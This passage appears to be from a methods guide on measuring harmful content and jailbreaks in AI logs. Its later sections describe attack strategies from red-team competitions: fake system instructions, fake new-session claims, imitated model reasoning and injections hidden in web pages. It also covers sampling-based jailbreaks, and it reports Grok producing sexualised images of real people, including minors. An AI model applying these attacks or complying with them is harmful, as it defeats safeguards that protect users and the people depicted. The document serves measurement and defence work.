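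Violations make up 5% of the sample, but the weighted estimate is 239,200 of 100 million views, or 0.24%, plus or minus 0.06 percentage points. A simple random sample of 10,000 views would have had a margin of 0.10 points, and matching the weighted sample's margin would have taken about 28,000 labels.

The two violations among the low-risk items account for a sixth of the estimate but about 89% of its variance. If the sample had included neither, the estimate would have been 0.20%. Favouring high-risk items more strongly makes this problem worse. One of Pinterest's simulations weighted sampling by the fourth power of the risk score. Violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few rarely chosen items dominated the result.

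The method's main advantage is that its estimates stay accurate on average when the enforcement model deteriorates. In another simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate. The interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. A count of flags would have fallen as the enforcement model caught fewer violations, making the platform seem safer. In production, the weighted samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

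### Errors in the labels

Weighted sampling removes the risk model's errors from the estimate but not the labelling model's, so the measured-rate formula applies to those labels too. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a labelling model with 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 0.1% would give a measured rate of 0.19%. Pinterest therefore adjusts its prompts to reduce false positives first, as long as recall stays acceptable.

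The company normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and people's gets close to the smallest change the team needs to detect. This rule is reasonable because the correction might add more noise than it removes below that level, but it depends on measuring a very small false positive rate. If the measured rate is 0.2%, the threshold is a false positive rate of 0.02%, and a team would need to see no false flags in about 15,000 harmless items to be confident that the rate was lower.

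False positives can also create apparent surges, so Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. It labels the same sample again and sends the violations with the most influence on the estimate to policy experts. If the labelling model caused the rise, Pinterest measures the model's error rates again and corrects the estimates for the affected days.

Pinterest claims that labelling with language models is far cheaper and about 15 times faster than human review alone, at comparable quality. Whether the quality is comparable depends on whether the human standard is one reviewer or several. In two policy areas, the majority vote of three language-model labels had an F1 score 1.8 and 0.6 points below that of a single trained reviewer. The majority vote of three reviewers was 3.4 and 2.7 points above it.

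Pinterest keeps its absolute violation rates confidential, along with the labelling model's error rates for each policy. Dobi and colleagues publish simulations that let others test the method, but nobody outside the company can check Pinterest's estimates or tell whether they need correcting. Pinterest reports that prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is a reason not to use the number of reports as a substitute for measuring it.

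### Auditing the unflagged records

A team that has already reviewed every flagged record can save effort by sampling only the unflagged ones. In the running example, reviewers have confirmed 900 violations but don't know how many more there are among the 989,110 unflagged conversations. Labelling a random sample of these lets the team estimate that number, and therefore recall, which could not be calculated from the log alone.

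Suppose people read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no violations. If the true rate among unflagged conversations were 0.1%, a sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time, so a rate that high is only just plausible. The rule of three is a general shortcut for this limit, which is about 3 ÷ n when a sample of n records contains no cases. Here that allows up to 989 missed violations, so recall could be as low as 900 ÷ (900 + 989), or 48%.

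| Unflagged conversations read, with no violation found | Most violations plausibly missed | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,891 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 989 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 297 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 99 | 90% |

The last row would be an unlikely result. Because the classifier actually missed 100 violations, a sample of 30,000 should contain about three, and it would contain none only 5% of the time. An audit of 3,000 would find none 74% of the time. A company could easily run such an audit every month, find no violations and wrongly conclude that its classifier catches them all.

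Reading more of the records that scored just below the threshold improves the estimate for those records but can make the worst case for the total higher. Suppose that 50,000 of the unflagged conversations score just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 misses. If the team spends 2,000 of its 3,000 reviews there and finds three violations, it can estimate about 75 misses in that group, which is close to the truth. But if the other 1,000 reviews turn up nothing, the remaining 939,110 conversations could still contain as many as 2,817 violations, making the team's worst case almost three times as bad.

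Volunteers in a study by Wolfe and colleagues overlooked 30% of rare objects. If people reading logs overlooked violations at the same rate, an audit of 3,000 items might find none even though the classifier had missed about 1,413 violations, and recall could be as low as 39%.

### Combining human and machine labels

An audit that relies only on human labels does not use the classifier's predictions for the other records. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines a small number of human labels with machine labels for everything else. In the paper's experiments on real data, confidence intervals computed by treating machine predictions as correct never contained the true value.

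The method needs a random sample of the whole log, with each record labelled by both a person and the classifier. The simplest version doesn't require separate estimates of recall or the false positive rate. It subtracts the classifier's violation rate in the sample from the human rate, then adds the result to the classifier's rate for the rest of the log. In the running example, people might label 10,000 random conversations and find 10 violations, while the classifier flags 109 of the same conversations. The difference is (10 − 109) ÷ 10,000, or −0.99 percentage points. Adding that to the classifier's 1.089% gives an estimated violation rate of about 0.1%.

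With this classifier, however, the simplest version is worse than ignoring the machine. The human labels alone give a margin of 0.06 percentage points, and the combination gives 0.20, because it takes on all the randomness of the false flags. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the version that deals with this, in which a number λ (lambda) controls how much the machine labels count:

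prevalence = λ × machine rate in the rest of the log + average of (human label − λ × machine label) in the sample

For any fixed λ, this has no systematic error even if the machine labels do. At λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. A well-chosen λ can make the margin no wider than that of the human labels alone, and the improvement depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree. For the running example, with the better version of the second classifier described earlier (the one that keeps 95% of true flags and 5% of false ones), the results would be:

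| Machine labels | Best λ | Margin with 10,000 human labels | Human labels needed for the precision of 10,000 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.062 points | 10,000 |
| First classifier | 0.08 | 0.060 points | about 9,300 |
| Both classifiers in sequence | 0.63 | 0.042 points | about 4,600 |

A million labels from the first classifier save only 7% of the human work, because 92% of its flags are false. Adding the second classifier saves more than half. A company measuring a rare violation should therefore improve precision before expecting much from this method. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet and colleagues, 2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many human labels a study needs. If the machine labels are uninformative, the formulas give the same number as for human labels alone.

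In practice, analysts have to estimate the best λ from the same small sample, and the error this adds can outweigh the benefit of the machine labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for data that follow a bell curve, machine labels help only if their correlation with the human labels is at least 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With 102 human labels, the minimum is 0.1. The first classifier's correlation with the truth is 0.27, but the result doesn't cover rare yes-or-no labels, which don't follow a bell curve. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no violations, which would leave the analyst with no basis for choosing λ.

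Fiedler found that this method was more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor. Its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time throughout his simulations. However, people have to label new records from each log that the company wants to measure. The company can't reuse old review decisions, because they mostly cover records that the classifier had flagged.

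### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The figures appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, sets them beside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed, which gives the last column:

| Sign | Users in a week | Messages | Users, out of 800 million |
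|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so adding the rows together would overstate the number of users. The figures count signs in conversations, not diagnoses.

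OpenAI developed its definitions with clinicians, but it did not publish the sample size, the classifier's recall or its false positive rate. It also didn't say whether it had corrected the percentages for error. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

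If 0.07% is the share of users flagged, with no correction for classifier errors, the true share could be very different. With 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% (both invented), the corrected figure would be 0.025%, or about 200,000 people. With 50% recall and no false positives, it would be 0.14%, or about 1.1 million.

False positives matter more when the estimate counts users instead of messages. Suppose the average user sends 50 messages a week and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Those mistakes would account for only a tenth of the 0.01% of messages. But if each mistake involved a different user, they would affect about 0.05% of users, which is most of the 0.07%. OpenAI doesn't explain how many flagged messages a user must have to be counted, and a requirement of two or more would remove nearly all of this effect.

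The estimate suggests that the number of people involved is large, since even the lowest corrected figure is hundreds of thousands a week. It isn't evidence that the problem is growing or shrinking, because OpenAI gave no earlier rates and says future measurements may not be directly comparable.

### Estimates of sexualised images from Grok

Two months later, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

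The centre, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of these (65%) as sexualised and 101 (0.5%) as sexualised images of children. The centre scaled these counts up to estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338 respectively for the full set.

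These totals are less precise than they look. The 3 million estimate comes from a sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone could put it off by about 30,000 in either direction. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classifier errors could affect the estimate more than chance does. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on the news site Creati.ai, puts the classifier's F1 score at 95%, though a news article is a weak source for a technical figure. If it is right, the true share of sexualised images would be about 59% if every error was a false flag and about 72% if every error was a miss, which would put the total between 2.7 million and 3.3 million. The headline finding would still hold, because sexualised images were so common in the sample.

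The figure for children is much more vulnerable to classification errors, because fifty wrong classifications among 20,000 images would account for half of it. In *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a spokesperson for the centre told SW Londoner that the estimate came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample", which doesn't quite match the descriptions of an AI-assisted analysis. Both could be true if people checked the images that the software flagged, which would remove false flags but wouldn't find images the software missed.

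Much of the disagreement about the 3 million figure comes from the definition of "sexualised". Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the definition covered photorealistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual positions and fluids. The centre didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the centre acknowledged it couldn't tell which images were edits of real photographs, whether the originals were already sexualised or whether the people in them had consented. The figure is therefore not an estimate of non-consensual images.

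A separate count by the *New York Times* helps to test the result. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used one model to find images containing women and another to classify those as sexual or not. They ran both on 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, and they call this estimate conservative.

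The centre's 65% includes images of men and children, while the 41% covers only women. The Independent reports that almost 2 million of the centre's 3 million images showed women, which is about 43% of all the images in the period the centre studied. The two results for women are close, despite different samples and software. Both would be too high or too low if the two sets of models made similar mistakes, and the *Times* article doesn't give error rates from its manual check.

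An earlier report from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of the images as showing people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes images that weren't sexualised, so it isn't comparable with the centre's 0.5%. It is also sensitive to error. If Gemini mistook one adult in a hundred for a minor, about half of the 2% would be mistakes.

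The rate fell quickly after X restricted the feature. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of the images in a newer sample, from 13 and 14 January, showed people in minimal attire. Applying the 65% from early January to the whole month would greatly overstate the total. The lower rate also covers only what Grok posted on X. Users could still make far more explicit images through Grok's own app and website, where the results were private and outsiders could not sample them.

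## Identifying attack types and following them over time

A violation rate can stay the same while the mix of attacks behind it changes. Suppose the 1,000 violations in the running example are 700 role-play jailbreaks, in which the user asks the model to play a character without rules, and 300 harmful requests written in code. If the next month's log has 300 role-play jailbreaks and 700 coded requests, prevalence is still 0.1%, but a company that spent the month training its model to resist role-play has been working on the less common attack. To notice the change, analysts have to sort violations by type. They can label each record from a fixed list of techniques, or group similar records and look at what each group has in common.

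### Fixed lists and clusters

With a fixed list, experts define the techniques in advance, and a person or a language model gives each record every label that applies. The usual list in computer security is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Lists of jailbreak techniques are newer and still changing. *SoK* (2026), a classification of attacks that insert instructions into the text an AI system reads, cites a list from the industry consortium MLCommons that was at version 0.7.0 in February 2026. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) arranges jailbreak techniques in a hierarchy. The researchers refined it with results from a red-team challenge and used it to label a set of Italian conversations. GPT-5 got better at detecting jailbreaks when its prompt included this list of techniques.

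A fixed list of attack types lets analysts count the same categories every month, but it has no label for new attacks. Some of these end up under "other", so growth in that category is a useful warning. A language model may instead give a new attack the nearest existing label, which the analyst then sees as a rise in an old technique. If a company adds a new label in June, its chart will show no cases before June unless someone relabels the earlier records.

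Clustering finds attack types in the records themselves. A program converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and then groups the texts whose numbers are close together. Ganguli and colleagues used this method and noticed kinds of attack they hadn't asked for. However, the groups can change from one run to the next. One large group in May could become three smaller ones in June, and an analyst who follows only the largest would report a decline that didn't happen.

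The two methods work best in turn. Clustering finds a candidate attack type, experts define it, and the definition goes into the next version of the list. Analysts can then label old and new logs using the same version.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built a clustering system called Clio to study how people use Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. Extract features. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Ordinary software counts features such as the number of messages.
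2. Group by similarity. A program turns one of the answers into an embedding. An algorithm called k-means then divides the conversations into a chosen number of groups, often thousands, by assigning each to the nearest group centre.
3. Describe the groups. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Arrange them in a hierarchy. Claude places the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down.
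5. Remove private detail. The system drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and Claude deletes any description that could identify a person or a small organisation.

The question in the first step determines what the conversations in each group have in common. Asking about the topic puts all the conversations about explosives together, whatever method the users tried. Asking about the user's style of prompting is more likely to group conversations that use the same jailbreak for different purposes. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so an analyst could afford to process the same log several times with different questions.

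Clio's best-known result is that it reconstructed the topics of a test set with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Claude wrote the test set, which had 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations without help, then assigned each group to one of the 20 topics.

This is good evidence that Clio can sort ordinary conversations into known categories, but weaker evidence that it can discover new ones, because the team supplied the 20 topics for the last step. When Clio produced its own top-level headings, the team only judged by eye whether the results were sensible. Most were, but many of the conversations about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", and an attack could go unnoticed under a heading like that.

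The 94% accuracy was also measured on harmless topics. On a second set of conversations, about topics such as illegal drug manufacture, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to overlapping categories and to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the test conversations worse.

The topics in the test were also far more common than most violations. Suppose one of 20 topics made up only 1,000 of a million conversations, and Clio misplaced 6% of all conversations, with the errors spread evenly. The group for the rare topic would contain 940 conversations that belonged there and about 3,150 that didn't, so more than three-quarters of the group would be misplaced.

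### What Clio found

For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A few accounts may be responsible for a whole pattern of abuse, and the system would otherwise delete the groups that staff are looking for. A small number of authorised staff can also trace results to individual accounts.

In one case, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they were a spam operation. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a post published with the paper, dates the operation to late September. A second group of accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others resold access to Claude. Several of these operations used formats that a search for matching text would have missed. Staff investigated the accounts before banning them, so these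 findings are confirmed. They don't show how many operations Clio missed, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

The team also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

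The useful groups were those where the two disagreed. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 31% of the conversations in a group of role-plays on sensitive themes.

That 31% does not measure recall, because some of the other conversations may have been harmless. The team treated the Claude model's scores as ground truth for this comparison. The scores correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings of 200 conversations, which is good enough for choosing where to look but not for settling a disputed case. If the model and the classifiers both miss a kind of violation, the comparison shows no disagreement.

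### Mining jailbreak tactics from logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) clustered methods of attack instead of topics. The researchers took two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had not been told to attack anything. They selected single-exchange conversations that OpenAI's Moderation API had flagged, then kept the 16,854 prompts to which a lightly safety-trained model gave a reply that Llama Guard judged harmful.

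The researchers identified 35 tactics by hand from about 200 of the prompts. GPT-4 then went through all the prompts, separated the underlying request from its disguise and named each tactic it recognised, including new ones. It found 105,438 instances, which came to 5,688 distinct tactics after a program merged those with similar definitions. The new tactics included putting a content warning before the harmful text and disguising harm as humour.

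The count of 5,688 tactics depends on how similar two definitions must be before the program merges them. It is also probably far from complete. LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526 distinct tactics and WildChat 3,903, which add up to only 741 more than the combined total. If the merging worked consistently, few tactics appeared in both collections, and a third collection would probably add many more. The selection also excluded any attack that the Moderation API had failed to flag in both the prompt and the reply, so the method could find new tactics only in conversations that an existing classifier had already flagged.

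Later work has used the collection and tried to fill this gap. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reuses the mined tactics, but criticises WildTeaming for combining them at random without using the results of earlier attacks. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) added dates, assembling 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, partly from archived copies of a website where users shared jailbreaks and voted on them.

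Piet and colleagues also propose a way to find jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. Their "active monitoring" splits a suspicious prompt into the disguise and the harmful request, attaches the disguise to other known harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. If it does, the disguise is a working jailbreak. At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for a classifier that the team retrained every week. But it caught some new kinds of attack that the retrained classifier missed, including computer-generated strings of text. Piet and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible threats for analysts, because it raises too many false alarms to retrain a classifier automatically.

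### Published findings on attacks

Showing a trend requires measuring the same thing in the same way at two or more times. Most published figures on attacks don't meet this condition, though they can still be informative.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents, powered by 22 models, to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. Automated judges ruled on each attempt, and experts heard appeals. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper's overall success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it is calculated per session. Attacks hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

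The researchers clustered the successful attacks and found templates that worked on many tasks with little change. One template got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of tasks. Common strategies included fake system instructions, claims that a new session had begun, and text imitating the model's reasoning so that the model seemed to have already approved the request. Because the clustering covered only successes, it can't show whether these strategies work especially well or people tried them more often. The competition data are detailed but cover only one month. The organisers also introduced new tasks every week, so a change in the success rate from the first week to the last wouldn't be evidence of a trend.

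Another contest that September shows why results from two dates don't establish a trend either. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, counted how many of 217 active players solved each of 11 challenges over ten days. About 98% solved the introductory challenge and 34% the last one. Players solved 82.5% of the challenges about manipulating a model's output and 74.6% of those about extracting data. In the spring competition, leaking confidential information had been the easier goal, with a success rate of 17.1% against 8.9% for producing prohibited content. This reversal is much more likely to come from differences between the challenges the two sets of organisers built than from attackers getting worse at extracting data between April and September.

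Developers' records of real misuse cover longer periods. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from each summary and matched them to version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK. According to Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, this produced 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account. Anthropic concluded that attackers are using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

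A year of data labelled from one version of one list could support a trend if the accounts were a fair sample, but Anthropic acknowledges that they include only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Someone who asked for one phishing email leaves little to assess, so the sample probably favours long, complex operations. If investigators also got better at recognising such operations during the year, their share of the cases would grow even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same. The study is convincing evidence that AI-assisted attacks of this kind exist, but much weaker evidence of how fast they are spreading.

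Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more plainly a set of cases, covering operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and influence operations. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that only one case involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models. Fewer people may have used those models, or used them for less time, so the count doesn't show that they are safer. Comparing rates of misuse would require the number of users for each model.

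The best evidence of a trend among these findings comes from Google, which searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. SecurityWeek reports that Google looked for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Google found that many matches were false positives from research papers, blog posts and security articles that discussed such attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025.

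Running the same scan over stored copies from different dates rules out a change in method, the most obvious source of a false trend. The result still covers only three months, and its strength depends on the number of cases. A rise from 50 cases to 66 could easily be chance, unlike a rise from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive might also have included more pages, or different ones, in February. Because the scan starts from known patterns, it can't measure the growth of attacks that use new ones.

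### Why a count can rise

Suppose that in the running example reviewers open a random half of the flagged conversations and confirm 450 violations. The next month, one thing changes. Each row of this table shows a different possibility:

| What changed | Flags | Share flagged | Confirmed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,890 | 1.089% | 450 |
| More users: a fifth more conversations of every kind | 13,068 | 1.089% | 540 |
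| More attacks: 1,200 violations in the same million conversations | 11,068 | 1.107% | 540 |
| A new model, which complies with 200 harmful requests that the old one refused | 11,068 | 1.107% | 540 |
| A new policy, which bans 200 conversations that the old one allowed | 11,068 | 1.107% | 540 |
| A changed classifier, with a looser threshold | 12,908 | 1.291% | 460 |
| More reviewers, who open 60% of flags instead of half | 10,890 | 1.089% | 540 |

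Five of the six changes raise confirmed violations by exactly 20%, so a reported 20% rise could come from any of those five. Dividing violations by the number of conversations shows that extra users caused the rise in the second row. Dividing by the number of reviews shows when extra reviewers caused it, because the share of opened records that are violations stays at 8.3%.

An increase in attacks, a new model and a new policy are harder to tell apart because their rows are identical. To recognise the effect of a new model, the company can count harmful requests separately from harmful replies. If people made as many harmful requests as before but got more harmful replies, the model is the likely cause. The company can also send a fixed set of old attacks to both the old and new models. To measure the effect of a new policy, it can have people relabel a sample of last month's records under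 the new wording.

Even a real rise in attacks may come from one account running a script, so the company should check the account rate as well.

Several of these changes tend to happen together. When a company launches a model, it may gain users, attract people who want to test the safeguards, revise its policy and update its classifiers in the same week. Comparing totals from the month before and the month after then shows only the combined effect. To find out how much each change contributed, the company has to stagger the changes or measure each one separately.

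### A looser threshold

The changed classifier in the table is the most misleading case. True prevalence stays at 0.1%, but an engineer has lowered the threshold, which moves recall from 90% to 92% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.2%. The measured rate becomes:

0.92 × 0.001 + 0.012 × 0.999 = 1.291%

This is 18.5% higher than the previous 1.089%, although users behaved exactly as before. Of the 2,018 additional flags, 1,998 are false.

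An analyst who corrects for error rates but uses the old ones will make the apparent increase larger. The correction gives (0.01291 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.33%, so violations appear to have more than tripled. With the new error rates, it gives the correct 0.1%.

### Silent changes to the Perspective API

Users of the Perspective API often didn't know when their classifier changed, unlike an engineer who lowers a threshold. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered this free service since 2017. It scores text for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion.

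Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, tested how much the scores had changed. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings for testing whether language models continue them in a toxic way. Its creators had scored it with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023, the number of prompts above the 0.5 threshold had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

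The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had published toxicity results for 37 language models, adding new models over several months without updating the earlier scores. When the benchmark was about six months old, rescoring the models' stored outputs changed the share of toxic text for 13 of them. It also produced 24 changes of rank, because a model's rank can change even when its own score doesn't. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place on the same outputs.

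In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They found that Jigsaw had retrained the classifier without letting users stay on a fixed version and without publishing a list of changes. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said that it couldn't announce them all. Hartmann and colleagues accept that retraining was justified, since slurs and coded language change, but they object that nobody outside Jigsaw could tell which version had produced a given score.

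Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stop on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers will at least be able to run a new classifier on the same text and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. A company that labels its logs with another company's hosted model faces the same risk, and it may have much less warning.

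### Keeping the measurement comparable

The most direct remedy is to rescore old records with one unchanged classifier. To compare March with September, the analyst runs both logs through the same model, with the same prompt, policy wording and threshold. If only the threshold has changed, the analyst can apply one threshold to the stored scores. Otherwise, rescoring requires the original text, so the comparison can go back only as far as the company has kept it. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers always rescore earlier work before comparing new results with it, and treat the earlier results as out of date if the text isn't available.

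When a company replaces a classifier, it can run both the old and new versions on the same traffic for a few weeks. In the example, the looser version flags everything that the stricter one did, plus 2,018 more records. Reviewers who opened 200 of the additional records would expect to find about two violations, and would know within a day that the apparent rise was false. The company can't reliably divide all later figures by a conversion factor calculated from the overlap, here 1.185, because the factor depends on prevalence. If violations rose to 1% of the log, the correct factor would be 1.12.

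A company can detect unannounced changes by storing a fixed set of records, scoring it every week and comparing the results with the first run. Since the records never change, any difference must come from the classifier or the software around it. A prompted language model may give different answers to the same text, so the team first has to repeat the run several times to learn how much variation is normal. The set also has to be large enough to reveal small changes. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, a set of 10,000 harmless records produces about 20 more flags, but a set of 500 produces about one. For benchmarks such as HELM, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest rescoring a control set whenever someone adds a model, and rescoring every earlier model if the control results have changed.

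Following attack types over time depends on a dated log of changes. Besides the classifier, threshold and policy versions already stored with each record, the log should include model launches, new versions of the technique list, mass bans and changes in the number of reviewers. If violations jump on the date of a logged change, that change is the first explanation to check, but a jailbreak that spreads on social media can also change the numbers overnight.

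### Why a frozen classifier grows stale

Freezing a classifier means that results from different periods are measured the same way, but the classifier can miss more attacks as attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their dated collection and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so the miss rate would presumably rise faster if attackers were testing their prompts against it.

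Such a decline can hide a real increase. Suppose violations in the running example rise from 1,000 to 1,100, while the frozen classifier's recall falls from 90% to 80%. It now catches 880 instead of 900, so the company reports a small improvement. Changes in harmless traffic can also affect the count. If a new film makes thousands of people ask about poisons, false flags will rise even though the classifier and the attackers have not changed.

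Regular retraining keeps a detector current. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs every week on labels it had produced itself, with no new human labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%. It worked because most of the jailbreaks changed gradually, and Piet and colleagues warn that it fails on completely new attacks. Weekly retraining over ten months also produces about 40 versions of the classifier, and a count from the first isn't comparable with a count from the last. Freezing the classifier was meant to solve this problem.

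A company can use the updated classifier to find attacks and keep the frozen one to compare periods. Clustering helps analysts decide when to replace the frozen one. Each time they confirm a new type of attack, they can check how many examples the frozen classifier catches, and replace it if it misses too many. They should then rescore the old logs with the new classifier. It may find attacks from last year that nobody could recognise at the time, in which case last year's published figure was too low and the company should revise it.

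## Comparing attack success rates between red-team exercises

Comparing two red-team exercises is harder than comparing two months of a log, because each team designs its own exercise. Suppose a team reports that its new jailbreak succeeds 65% of the time and an older one 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the usual one. If the first figure measured survival over two years and the second over three, we could not conclude that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part.

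They argue that a comparison is sound if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its own quantity accurately. Significance tests don't check either condition. They only help to rule out chance as the cause of a difference.

### Attempts per goal

An attack success rate is the share of goals that an attacker meets, and evaluators can define meeting a goal in several ways. Suppose a team tries four jailbreak templates on ten harmful requests. The first template works on four requests, and the second works on two, including one that the first also worked on. The third and fourth work on one new request each.

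| What the team counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 8 of 40, or 20% |
| Requests on which the best single template succeeds | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Requests on which at least one template succeeds | 7 of 10, or 70% |

Researchers publish all three figures as attack success rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues found "Top-1" used as a label for both the second and the third. The second figure is also too high if the team picks the best template using the same ten requests, since some of that template's lead may be luck.

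The number of attempts can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack. Huang and colleagues (2023) reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies settings such as temperature. The team collected eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG adds a computer-generated string of text to the request and adjusts it over 500 steps, but the team collected only one reply to the final version of each request.

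If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries too, for instance by using 392 of the strings it produced during its search.

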